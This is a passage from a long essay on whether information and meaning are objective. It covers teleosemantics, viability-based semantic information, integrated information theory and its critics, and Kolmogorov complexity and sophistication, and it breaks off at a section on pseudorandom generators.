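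The definition of functional content does not settle which description gives the content of the frog's state, because the modeller has to list the possible states first. If the list contains "fly" and "no fly", the content will be "fly". On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the content is a set of probabilities, perhaps 95% for a fly and 5% for a drifting seed. Nobody has to pick one description, but the frog's state is then not false when the frog snaps at a seed.

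The objection is less damaging than Fodor thought. All three candidates concern the thing in front of the frog, not the weather or the depth of the pond. A frog that never distinguishes flies from other food may have no state precise enough to mean one rather than the other. The theory would be in more trouble if human thoughts were indeterminate in the same way, since people clearly can think about flies as such.

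The accidental duplicate raises a different problem. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning copies a frog instead. The copy snaps at flies and eats them just as the original does, but it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory its brain states are not about anything. Millikan accepted this. On her account, functions depend on history, so even the copy's heart does not yet have the function of pumping blood. On Shea and his co-authors' account, the copy would start to acquire content once success began to reinforce its responses.

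Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition avoids the problem for perception, because scrambling what the copy sees would make it starve, just as it would the original. Memory is harder for the definition to handle. Suppose that lightning copies a bird that has hidden food. The copies' memories match the hiding places and have value if we consider only copies that appear in the original's forest, but they match nothing if we consider copies that appear anywhere. The definition needs probabilities for the starting states, and a single accident does not determine them, so the reference-class problem returns.

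### Whose survival, and for how long

The most direct challenge to the physical definition is that somebody has to choose the measure of persistence and the time span. If we scramble a bird's memory of where it hid its food, the bird loses nothing over a minute but may starve over a year. Over two centuries, the scrambling makes no difference because the bird will be dead either way. The work on drug delivery likewise found that the result depends strictly on when one measures viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert conceded in 2018 that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Yet Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, wrote in 2025 that the function emerges from the system's own dynamics and is not imposed from outside.

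The 2018 paper offers some grounds for the later claim. A viability function applies to any physical system, whereas a utility function has to suit a particular task, and almost any goal requires an agent to go on existing. We might also be able to derive the viability function from the states that the system tends to settle into. We could then choose the time span, system boundary and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert left open which of their quantities to maximise, and maximising different ones could lead to different choices.

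Honeybees show why the choice matters. A worker that detects a mammal near the hive may sting it, and usually dies as a result. The worker will probably live longer if we scramble its information about mammals, so the information has negative value and the bee counts as misrepresenting the world. The same information helps the colony survive, so it has positive value if we take the whole colony as the system. A biologist who measures reproduction instead of survival will also give it positive value, since workers mostly pass on their genes by helping their relatives.

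An experiment could check each of these verdicts. The definition therefore avoids the strongest form of Searle's charge, because whether a colony collapses does not depend on anybody's interpretation. It also improves on the bare grouping of roulette pockets, since the consequences for the system determine which distinctions matter. Why survival should be the consequence that counts remains an open question. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) generalises the method so that viability no longer has the primary role. The same scrambling can then measure how information affects other features of a system, but an investigator has to choose which feature to measure.

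## The view that some information is intrinsic to a system

Scrambling a bird's memory can show that the memory helps it survive, but someone still has to choose survival as the criterion. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that one kind of information needs no such choice, because it consists of the effects a system has on itself. He has worked on this idea since 2004 as part of integrated information theory, which is mainly a theory of consciousness.

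Tononi starts from experience because he thinks it is the clearest case of something that exists for itself and not for an onlooker. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it forms a single whole, it has a definite border, and its contents stand in relations to one another. They then look for a physical property to match each one. By "physical" they mean only that a thing can affect and be affected, which an experimenter can check by setting its state and seeing what follows.

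### Correlation without effects

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast information intrinsic to a system with Shannon information. In their simplest example, units A and B both take their input from a third unit, X, and have no effects. A and B still carry Shannon information about X and about each other.

Suppose X is a fair coin toss and each unit copies it over its own 11% line, like the two unconnected receivers that Lombardi and her co-authors described. Anyone who sees that A is on can predict with 80% confidence that B is on. But if an experimenter reaches in and switches A on, B is on only half the time, as it was before:

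$$P(B{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.80 \qquad P(B{=}1 \mid \text{do}(A{=}1)) = 0.50$$

The "do" marks an intervention. Tononi agrees with those who say that no information passes without a physical link, but he requires much more than a link.

The contrast with Shannon is less sharp here than Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest. The table $p(y \mid x)$ that describes a channel already gives the probability of each output when a sender sets the input, so engineers study interventions too. But Shannon did not require a system to affect itself, let alone to do so as a whole.

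### What a cut destroys

Some toy systems illustrate this. Each is made of units that are on or off and update once a second. An experimenter sets the units to every possible state equally often and measures how much the present state reveals about the next one. She then cuts the system in two by replacing the signals between the parts with random digits, and measures again. If there are several possible cuts, she uses the one that reduces the measured information least.

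| System | Bits about its own next state | Bits after the cut | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both copy an outside unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B each copy themselves | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B copy each other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B copy each other, and C copies itself | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The number of bits lost is a simplified version of integrated information. Tononi's measure, $\varphi_s$, compares probabilities differently and covers causes as well as effects.

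Adding C to the pair adds one bit of Shannon information but reduces the integrated information to zero, because cutting C off loses nothing. An engineer using Shannon's theory can draw a system's border wherever it is convenient, but Tononi's theory draws it around the set of units whose $\varphi_s$ is higher than that of any overlapping set, which he calls a complex. A and B form a complex here, and C is outside it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a digital camera. Its light sensors do not affect one another, so cutting the array in half loses nothing, and the picture is information only for whoever looks at it.

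Integrated information is also calculated for a system's current state, whereas mutual information is an average over all its states. If a unit switches on only when both of its inputs are on, changing one input can affect the unit only while the other is on. The same system can therefore have more integrated information in one state than in another.

The last requirement is structure. For Shannon, what a whole system reveals already includes whatever its parts reveal. Tononi instead counts the causes and effects of every subset of units, and the ways in which these overlap, as a structure. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe how this might account for the experience of space. In a flat grid of units connected to their neighbours, any cut that divides a connected patch in two loses information, while a set of scattered units can be divided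 without losing any. Only connected patches therefore enter the structure, and they overlap in the same way as the regions we can pick out in our visual field. A chain whose connections all run one way has a structure with a direction, which Tononi's group compares with the feeling of time passing.

### Meaning without a reader

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe a woman, Alice, who sees her house on fire, worries about her cat and texts Bob. Shannon's theory covers the text message. On their account, the meaning is the structure that Alice's brain supports at that moment, so "the feeling is the meaning", and the meaning would be much the same if she had dreamt the fire.

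On this view, information that a researcher can extract from a brain need not mean anything to the brain's owner. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi point to the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Researchers can read sensory, motor and even emotional variables from its activity, yet surgeons can remove it without changing the patient's experience much. Similarly, we can tell the time from a tree's shadow, but that does not mean the tree has any information about the time. The theory implies that ordinary digital computers are not wired to form large complexes, so their outputs would mean something only to conscious readers, however well the computers performed.

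Communicating meaning then requires a similar structure in the receiver as well as an intact message. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi imagine two people whose states match one to one, but whenever one says "gnat" the other hears "tang". The mutual information is perfect, as it was on the weather station's inverted line, but the meaning is not communicated.

But the theory has trouble explaining error. If Alice hallucinates the fire, her state has the same meaning it would have in a real fire, and nothing in its structure marks it as false. Tononi and Boly accept that experiences relate to the world by "matching", which comes in degrees, and not by reference. Matching describes how well evolution and learning have fitted a brain to its surroundings. It does not identify which particular experiences are mistaken, as Millikan's theory is meant to do. So even if Tononi is right about meaning, his account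 leaves out content that can be true or false.

### The photodiode and the proton

Searle reviewed a book by Christof Koch, an ally of Tononi's, in The New York Review of Books in January 2013. He objected that a theory built on information could not explain consciousness, because information exists only relative to somebody who is already conscious. Koch and Tononi replied that their starting point was "exactly the same as Searle's". They agreed that Shannon's information is relative to an observer and that consciousness is not. They had therefore introduced a different notion of information, which measures differences that matter to the system itself.

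Searle had also objected that consciousness cannot be spread over the universe like jam, because there must be a point where one mind ends and another begins. Koch and Tononi answered that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious, so individual Americans are conscious but the United States as a whole is not.

Searle quoted Tononi's 2008 claim that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". He replied that the photodiode has information only for someone who knows what it does. If Koch and Tononi had begun by separating absolute from observer-relative information, he argued, they should have classed the photodiode's information as observer-relative and concluded that photodiodes are not conscious. Searle also quoted Koch's claim that protons and neutrons, each made of three quarks, have a tiny amount of integrated information, and said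 that this information too was "all in the eye of the beholder".

This part of Searle's reply seems weak. If A and B copy each other, switching A on will switch B on a second later whether or not anybody understands the device. Searle accepted that nature contains such patterns and offered no separate argument about protons. He could say that a causal pattern is not yet information, but then the dispute is about the word "information", which Koch and Tononi had already said they were using in a new way.

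His other objection is much better. Even if they could define integrated information without reference to an observer and determine it from the physics of a system, he asked, why should that system feel anything? Tononi answers that he starts with experience and works out what its physical basis must be like, so he never tries to derive feeling from physics. That explains how he arrived at the theory, but it gives no reason to think that everything with the right structure has an experience.

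The philosopher Francis Fallon has defended the theory against Searle. He argues that integrated information is intrinsic by definition, so the charge of observer-relativity does not apply to it. He adds that Searle could have adopted the theory as an extension of his own. Searle held that the brain's causal powers produce consciousness, that other materials might have the same powers, and that running a program is not enough. Tononi agrees with all of this and specifies which causal powers are needed. Fallon is right about how much the two men shared, but defining a quantity as intrinsic does not make it so. We still have to check whether anyone can compute it without making an observer's choices.

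### Two senses of "informative"

In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette writes that a state is informative because it excludes alternatives, which reduces the uncertainty of someone who had those alternatives in mind. Since a photodiode has nothing in mind, Brette thinks the uncertainty belongs to the scientist who listed the possible states, and that it is a mistake to treat it as the device's own, as the theory does.

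He illustrates this with a photodiode that has always been kept in a box. If an experimenter will lift the box now and then, light is a possibility that the dark state excludes, so the dark state is informative. If the box will never be lifted, the dark state is the only possible one and excludes nothing. Yet the photodiode is physically identical now in both cases. Consciousness would then depend on what an experimenter might do later, and so could not be intrinsic.

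Larissa Albantakis, who works on the theory with Tononi, answered in the comments. The calculation holds everything outside the system fixed in its current condition, so future plans for the box are irrelevant. The result depends on whether the system itself could change the state of its units right now. She also said that a simple photodiode, which just follows the light, has no integrated information. The version in the group's 2014 paper has two inputs and feedback, but it has integrated information only when exactly one of the inputs is on.

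Her answer rules out both the boxes and the simple photodiode that Searle had ridiculed. The drawback is that the 2014 device can be in the same internal state under two different inputs but have integrated information under only one of them. "Intrinsic" therefore means that the relevant effects are those the system has on itself, though its surroundings can still affect how much integrated information it has.

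Brette's remaining objection is that the theory uses "information" in a formal sense but defends it by appeal to the everyday one, in which an experience informs somebody. Albantakis agreed that there are two senses. In *To be or to know?* (2022), she asks critics not to read psychology into the axiom. On her reading, it means only that an experience is specific, and it does not require anyone to have access to the alternatives. This makes the theory consistent but concedes most of Brette's point about the word, since being specific is not the same as informing anyone. A reader told that experience is obviously informative is likely to agree because they have the everyday sense in mind.

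### Units, grains and equal odds

Albantakis made another concession, which matters more for objectivity. She granted that people can debate the theory's assumption that everything physical comes down to a table of transition probabilities between states.

Barrett and colleagues list three decisions that someone must make to draw up that table: how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step to use, and what to count as a state of a component. The calculation also treats all states as equally likely beforehand, so their probabilities depend on how they are grouped. A neuron is silent with probability one third if it can be silent, fire once or fire several times, but with probability one half if we only distinguish silent from firing. The same problem arose for Shannon's entropy in the roulette example.

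Tononi calculates integrated information for every possible division of the system and keeps the division with the highest value, which is better than choosing one for convenience. He justifies this with the axiom that every experience has a definite border and the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most. Barrett and colleagues consider the axiom a reasonable assumption, but not one that introspection makes obvious. Anyone who rejects it loses the reason for preferring the maximum and is left with many objective quantities, none of which is *the* information in the system.

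Even with the rule, the calculation needs a complete list of divisions to search. A diagram of logic gates provides one. But the best theories in physics describe continuous fields, which do not come in separate components that update in steps, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that integrated information is not well defined for real physical systems. Nobody has computed it for one. A faster computer would not supply the missing definition, and even with a definition, the search would be enormous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Koch's figure that the 302 neurons of a nematode worm can be cut into parts in $10^{467}$ ways.

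### Naming neurons by their geometry

One part of the idea, that relations inside a system can fix what its states are about, can be studied experimentally. The same string of bits can be a picture or a song, depending on which program opens the file, but someone who is seeing a red square cannot equally well be seeing a green triangle. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) argues that if experience depends on the brain alone, brain states must fix their own content. He proposes to measure how far a representation $R$ falls short of this by the conditional entropy $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty that $R$ leaves about its interpretation $I$.

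Lässig tested the idea on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and every output neuron receives 50 connections of different strengths. He measured how similar each pair of neurons' lists of connection strengths were, which gave a 10-by-10 table. He then shuffled the neurons and tried to work out from the table alone which one stood for which digit. He went through all 3,628,800 possible orders and kept the one in which the table best matched a reference table.

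Lässig identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units during training (here, 20% of the hidden ones). In networks with standard training he got 38% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The two kinds of network were about equally good at recognising digits, so you can't tell from a network's performance on the task how orderly its internal relations are. When Lässig used only two of the neurons, his method did no better than guessing, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions.

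The weak point is the reference table, which Lässig made by averaging five networks in which he already knew which neuron stood for which digit. Someone with an atlas can name ten unlabelled towns from a table of the distances between them, but the distances alone don't reveal any town's name. The geometry does supply the 21.8 bits needed to find the right order among 3,628,800, but only to someone who knows that the neurons stand for the ten digits and has seen what digit networks look like.

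Lässig considered the objection that his matching procedure is an outside decoder. He replied that it discovers structure instead of imposing it, unlike the convention behind a picture file, and that the matching works across networks with different numbers of hidden units. He is right that separate training runs arrive at the same geometry without anyone having arranged it. But he acknowledged that he measured $H(I \mid R, C)$, where $C$ is the context, such as the kind of network and the set of images used to train it. He hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context too, and he could already tell digit networks from ones trained on pictures of clothing in 99.8% of cases with dropout. That decoder had also learned from labelled examples. The geometry greatly narrows the possible interpretations, and the labels determine which of the remaining ones is correct.

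The result also does not directly support Tononi's theory, because signals in these networks run only forwards, from the image to the answer, and on his theory a system without feedback has no integrated information.

### What has been tested by 2026

The most impressive evidence comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and varies little from place to place. Doctors now use an index based on these responses to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of the theory. But it is a proxy for integrated information, not an approximation to it, and they think the results fit weaker versions of the theory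 equally well, and arguably its main rival too.

That rival is global neuronal workspace theory, which says that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance for a large joint experiment called Cogitate, whose results were published in 2025. The data challenged predictions of both theories. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale complain that both theories nonetheless survived largely intact. They think such theories are too flexible to be proved wrong.

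Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, argues that a successful prediction can support a claim only if a failure would have counted against it. The third Cogitate prediction concerned connections between visual areas at the back of the brain, where Tononi expects to find the substrate of consciousness. A failure could have counted against that location, but the test did not reach the mathematical core of the theory. By this standard, a success could support only the location, and Cogitate could not have shown that integrated information is the right quantity, whatever the data had been.

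Testing the core of the theory would require a case where its formula makes it disagree with its rivals. Tononi has proposed one. Neurons that respond to colour can be silent because the picture is grey or because a surgeon has cooled them. He predicts that in the first case the person sees grey, and in the second has no experience of colour at all, not even of its absence. This is hard to test because, if the picture is grey in both cases, the rest of the brain receives the same signals and the person will presumably give the same report.

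## Compression as a test for structure

Tononi looked for information in the effects a system has on itself. In the 1960s, Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin had independently proposed measuring the information in a single string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. This approach doesn't consider where the string came from or who might read it. Kolmogorov later suggested dividing such a description into the string's regularities and its random detail. If there were only one right place to divide it, we could separate structure from noise without choosing a source.

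### The shortest program

To define Kolmogorov complexity, we first fix a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity. So do the first million digits of π, because a program that prints them needs only a method for computing the digits, plus the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-bit strings have a complexity below 990.

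Unlike entropy, which describes a source, Kolmogorov complexity describes an individual string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but each message can be as complex as we like. One of Weaver's relays can signal whether to print the King James Bible or the word "Yes", but the shortest program that prints the Bible presumably runs to millions of bits. Kolmogorov thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply them to the information in a novel. If a program can compute a source's probabilities, the average complexity of the source's strings still equals the source's entropy, apart from a constant that depends on the source.

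### Why the computer hardly matters

The shortest program for a string depends on the computer, or on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal computers. Since $U$ can run any program, it can run an interpreter $w$ that makes it behave like $V$, so that $U(wp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. Now let $p$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $V$. Then $wp$ prints $x$ on $U$, and therefore

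$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |w|$$

An interpreter $w'$ in the opposite direction gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |w'|$. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on $x$.

If the interpreters take a few thousand bits, the difference is negligible for a string of a billion bits. This is why Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, calls Kolmogorov complexity an objective measure. Shannon's engineer could choose whether to treat the digits of π as random, but Kolmogorov's definition leaves no such choice, because a long enough run of them has a short program on every universal computer.

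### A model and an index

A string can have high complexity but little structure. A thousand coin tosses almost certainly have close to the maximum complexity, and all of it is noise. Vitányi contrasts them with a list of observations of the planets. A short program for that list might consist of the laws of gravity with some parameters, followed by the measurement errors. To measure the list's structure, we would like to count only the bits that state the laws.

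Kolmogorov's proposal of 1974 uses finite sets. A model of $x$ is any finite set $S$ of strings that contains $x$. To describe $x$ with the help of $S$, we give a program that lists the members of $S$ and stops, and then the position of $x$ in the list. This is a two-part description, and its length is $K(S) + \log_2 |S|$. It can hardly be shorter than $K(x)$, since the two parts together make a program for $x$. If it comes within a tolerance of $c$ bits, so that

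$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| \le K(x) + c$$

then $S$ is a sufficient statistic for $x$. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the shortest description, and its $K(S)$ is the sophistication of $x$. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes sophistication as the amount of planning that went into constructing a string.

Kolmogorov's structure function displays the whole range of possible models:

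$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_{S \ni x} \{\, \log_2 |S| : K(S) \le \alpha \,\}$$

It gives the size, in bits, of the smallest set containing $x$ that we can describe in $\alpha$ bits.

### 110 ones in 1,000 digits

Suppose that the 11% line carries 1,000 digits. A technician who knows what the customer sent writes down a 1 for each digit that the line flipped and a 0 for each digit that it did not. Her record has 110 ones and no other pattern. About $2^{495}$ strings of 1,000 digits have exactly 110 ones, so picking out hers from a list of them takes about 495 bits. Naming the list takes about ten bits, because the number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, plus a constant for the program that generates the list. The table leaves out such constants:

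| Set of strings | Bits to name the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with 110 ones | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| One of $2^{100}$ equal blocks of those strings | 110 | 395 | 505 |
| The record alone | 505 | 0 | 505 |

If the record has no other pattern, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than 505 bits, then every set in the table except the first is sufficient. The simplest sufficient one is the set of strings with 110 ones, so the sophistication of the record is about ten bits plus a constant. Those ten bits specify the fault rate, and the other 495 specify where the faults fell. The structure function drops from 1,000 to 495 over the first ten bits of model. After that, each extra bit of model shortens the index by only one bit, because the extra bits only describe noise.

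Shannon's entropy is 500 bits for a source already known to produce ones 11% of the time. Describing the record without assuming a source takes about five bits more, plus the constant.

Statisticians use the same trade-off in a method called minimum description length. They compare a limited list of models whose codes they can compute, rather than all possible programs, and prefer the model with the shortest total. Suppose the technician suspects that the fault rate changed halfway through. She would need to state two numbers of ones, at about 9 bits each. If each half has 55 ones, the total is 510 bits, compared with 505 for a single number, so she drops the idea. If the first half has 5 ones and the second has 105, the total is only 422 bits, and she should keep it.

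Noise in Kolmogorov's sense differs from noise in Shannon's. The customer sent 1,000 fair coin tosses, so the received digits are also like fair coin tosses, with a complexity of about 1,000 bits and almost no sophistication. The entire received string is noise by this test, although each digit carries half a bit of information about what the customer sent. A technician repairing the line may care more about the 495 bits of "noise" in her own record, which encode when the faults occurred, than about the ten bits of structure.

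### Three ways to choose a model

One might object that choosing the shortest total description is itself somebody's preference. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, compares it with two other principles, each of which chooses among models up to a given complexity. One is maximum likelihood, which favours the smallest set that contains the string. The other favours the set in which the string is most typical, as measured by the randomness deficiency

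$$\log_2 |S| - K(x \mid S)$$

where $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it has the list $S$ available. The deficiency is near zero if nothing simple distinguishes $x$ from the other members.

In the technician's case, all three principles select the set of strings with 110 ones when the allowance is ten bits. This set is the smallest available, gives the shortest total, and leaves a deficiency near zero. The set of all strings has a deficiency of about 495 bits, because the record has a 505-bit description and a typical member needs 1,000 bits. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in 2004 that this agreement is general. Simple rescaling converts the best values under any one principle into those under the other two, with an error on the order of the logarithm of the string's length.

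The type of model also matters little. Vitányi shows that finite sets, computable probability distributions and programs that halt on every input all give the same sophistication, again up to a logarithmic term. He has to exclude programs that run forever on some inputs, because a universal computer is one of them. It could serve as a fixed-length model for every string, with everything specific to the string in its input, so every string would have a sophistication close to zero.

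This is much better evidence of objectivity than two laboratories getting the same figure after choosing the same source, because the three principles start from different ideas of a good model. But the logarithm of 1,000 is already ten bits, as much as the whole sophistication of the technician's record, so the agreement is informative only for long strings with a lot of structure.

It also doesn't explain why the simplest sufficient model should be the right one. Vitányi appeals to Occam's razor for this. Solomonoff's theory of prediction seems to support the razor, because it gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the theory as an attempt to meet two requirements about computability, and generalises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the attempt fails. Putnam argued that, for any computable method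 of prediction, we can write a program that always prints the digit the method considers less likely. The method then fails on a pattern that a simple enough program generates. Sterkenburg also criticises the claim that Solomonoff's approach gives Occam's razor a foundation.

### Constants and tolerances

The invariance theorem is weak for short strings because the constant can be larger than the string. An engineer could build a computer that prints the technician's record when given the one-digit program "1". The record's complexity would be 1 bit on that computer and about 505 on an ordinary one, and the theorem would still hold because an interpreter for that computer would contain the record. This computer is contrived, but interpreters for ordinary languages also take far more than ten bits.

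Small constants can matter even when everyone uses the same computer. Instead of giving the exact number of ones, we could say that it lies between 96 and 111, one of 63 ranges of that width. Naming the range takes 6 bits and picking out the record within it takes 498.5, for a total of 504.5 bits, compared with 505.2 when we give the exact number. The record's sophistication is therefore six bits or ten, depending on the tolerance and on the few instructions that define the ranges.

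A difference of four bits is harmless, but the choice of tolerance can matter far more. A string of a million digits might have two good models. One takes 800,000 bits to describe and gives a total description 10 bits longer than the shortest program. The other takes only 20 bits but gives a total 25 bits longer than the shortest program. At a tolerance of 24 bits, the string's sophistication is 800,000, and at 25 bits it is 20. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, proved that for every large enough tolerance $c$, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the tolerance rises by a small multiple of $\log c$.

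One remedy is to add the tolerance $c$ to the sophistication and take the smallest possible sum over all values of $c$. The result, called coarse sophistication, is 45 bits for the imaginary string, with no jump. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that it deals with the complaint that sophistication is "brittle". But we still cannot use it to measure the structure of an actual string, because nobody can compute it.

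### What nobody can compute or prove

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. If one could, we could add a few instructions to make it go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above some number $N$. Writing down $N$ takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits, so for a large enough $N$ the whole program would be shorter than $N$ bits. But it would print a string that no program shorter than $N$ bits can print, which is a contradiction.

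We can approach $K(x)$ from above, since every compressed file that unpacks to $x$ gives an upper bound. Aaronson and colleagues point out that sophistication is harder to approximate, because it requires a search for models and, for each model, a search for the shortest way to specify the string. Finding a shorter program for the string may also disqualify a model that had seemed sufficient, so an estimate of sophistication can go up as well as down.

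A theorem of Chaitin's also limits what can be proved about complexity. Suppose a program works through all the proofs that a list of true axioms allows. If some proof showed that a particular string had a complexity above $N$, the program could stop at the first such proof and print the string. But for a large enough $N$, the program would be too short to print a string that complex, so no such proof can exist. Each set of axioms therefore has a fixed limit above which it can't be used to prove the complexity of any particular string. Aaronson and colleagues note that a string's sophistication is at most its complexity plus a constant, since the string by itself is always a possible model. A proof that a string was highly sophisticated would therefore also prove that it was highly complex, so proofs of sophistication are limited in the same way.

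Vitányi proved that for every length $n$, some string has a sophistication of at least $n - \log_2 n - 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, up to a constant. For a string of a million binary digits, this bound is only about 29 bits below the full length, again up to a constant. Such strings consist almost entirely of structure, and Kolmogorov wondered whether anything like them occurs in nature.

Aaronson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that sophistication measures structure. They simulated cream mixing into coffee as particles on a two-dimensional grid, to measure how patterns form and disappear. The cup's entropy keeps rising, but the tendrils of cream are most intricate partway through. Sophistication does not capture this peak, because any short program that uses random numbers, such as their simulation, almost always produces strings of low sophistication. The model can be the set of all outputs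 about as probable as the one produced, and describing that set takes only the short program and a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the output's length.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore smoothed each picture of the cup and measured the compressed size of the smoothed version. When the particles interacted, this size rose to a peak comparable to the width of the simulated cup. They proved that it never becomes large when the particles do not interact. Someone has to decide how to smooth, so the method brings back the choice that sophistication was meant to remove. Aaronson and colleagues worried that the result might reflect quirks of human vision, but answered that averaging over neighbouring places is reasonable because physical forces act between neighbouring places. As with Jaynes's gases, physics gives reasons to prefer some choices but does not determine a single one.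 They also suggested that sophistication might work better if the programs' computing power were limited.

### Two problems for sophistication

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that the trouble with sophistication is fundamental. They think any measure of structure should change only within strict limits when we change the computer, as Kolmogorov complexity does, and should be neither close to zero for every string nor close to the complexity of every string. They find that every existing version of sophistication either violates one of these requirements or gives substantial values only to strings that would take an enormous amount of computation to produce.

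The simpler problem affects versions of sophistication that measure a model by the length of its number in a list of all programs. A universal computer can use a wasteful list in which the code for program $i$ has $2^i$ digits. This changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant, because the shortest program can begin with an interpreter for a better list. But these versions of sophistication can differ by a factor of two or more between two such computers for every string. Measuring a model by its shortest description, as in the definition above, solves this problem.

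The second problem remains after that repair. The invariance theorem allows a computer to add 20 bits to the description of every set except those with a single member. On such a computer, three of the totals in the table for the technician's record become 1,020, 525 and 525, while the total for the record alone stays at 505. With a tolerance of 10 bits, the only sufficient model is then the record itself, so the record's sophistication rises from about ten bits to 505 and the whole record counts as structure. Bloem and colleagues prove that, for sets and several other kinds of model, some computer makes every string count entirely as structure. If universal programs are allowed as models, another computer makes every string pure noise.

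A defender can reply that these computers are perverse, and that the tolerance should be larger on them. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has said how to find the right tolerance for a given computer, and ruling out perverse computers makes the measure depend on our judgement of which ones are natural. The invariance theorem was attractive because it seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

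These proofs don't apply to Vitányi's version, which allows only programs that halt on every input, though nobody has shown that it is independent of the computer. Bloem and colleagues object that it does not measure what people mean by structure. They take a universal program and make it stop after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function of its input's length. This function equals 61 at 3, and at 4 its value has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. The resulting program always halts, so it is a legitimate model, and it can produce any string that anyone could generate in practice. On some computers it will therefore be the minimal sufficient statistic of all such strings, and their sophistication will never exceed a fixed bound. The rules of a random text generator would then count as noise in its output, even if someone had written the collected works of Shakespeare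 into them.

Coarse sophistication has the same defect. With finite sets as models, it can exceed a fixed bound. But for any string that people could generate in practice, it is at most about twice the number of bits needed to write down $K(x)$, plus a constant. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, that is about 40 bits plus the constant.

Bloem and colleagues also give an informal reason to think that no further repair will work. We could model an image file of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* as an image, a painting, a Monet or that particular painting. All four models may give nearly the same total length, and nothing in the file makes one of them *the* structure and the others too general or too specific. The same problem arises when a program picks one of many simpler programs at random and runs it, because the output comes from both the simpler program and the one that picked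 it.

### What survives

These objections defeat the idea that each string has one correct amount of structure, but we can still compare models by total length. Bloem and colleagues accept that comparison and also keep randomness deficiency as a way of rejecting models. If a model is correct, the probability that a string has a deficiency above $k$ bits is less than $2^{-k}$. The fair-coin model encodes the technician's record in 1,000 bits, and we have a description of 505 bits. Even if the program that reads this description takes another 100 bits, the deficiency is at least 395 bits. We can therefore reject the fair coin without knowing the record's true complexity, because any short description is enough. Failing to compress a string does not show that it has no pattern, since we may not have found it.

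The structure function as a whole also changes little when we change the computer. Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the tolerance, not a single number. A different computer shifts each model's complexity by at most a constant, so the whole curve moves by at most a constant. For a long string, everyone will therefore find nearly the same curve, even though they may disagree about where structure ends.

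More data can help locate that point. If the technician has a hundred records, each with 110 ones, she can state the number 110 just once, which saves about 990 bits compared with describing each record on its own. The savings show that the number belongs to the structure the records share. For the image file, Bloem and colleagues suggest that we might need a second sample from the same source. But someone would have to choose that sample. Another Monet would favour the model "a Monet", a Vermeer "a painting", and a holiday photograph "an image".

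## Structure relative to computing power

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. This matters most for strings that are quick to produce but slow to recognise, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that resembles coin flips.

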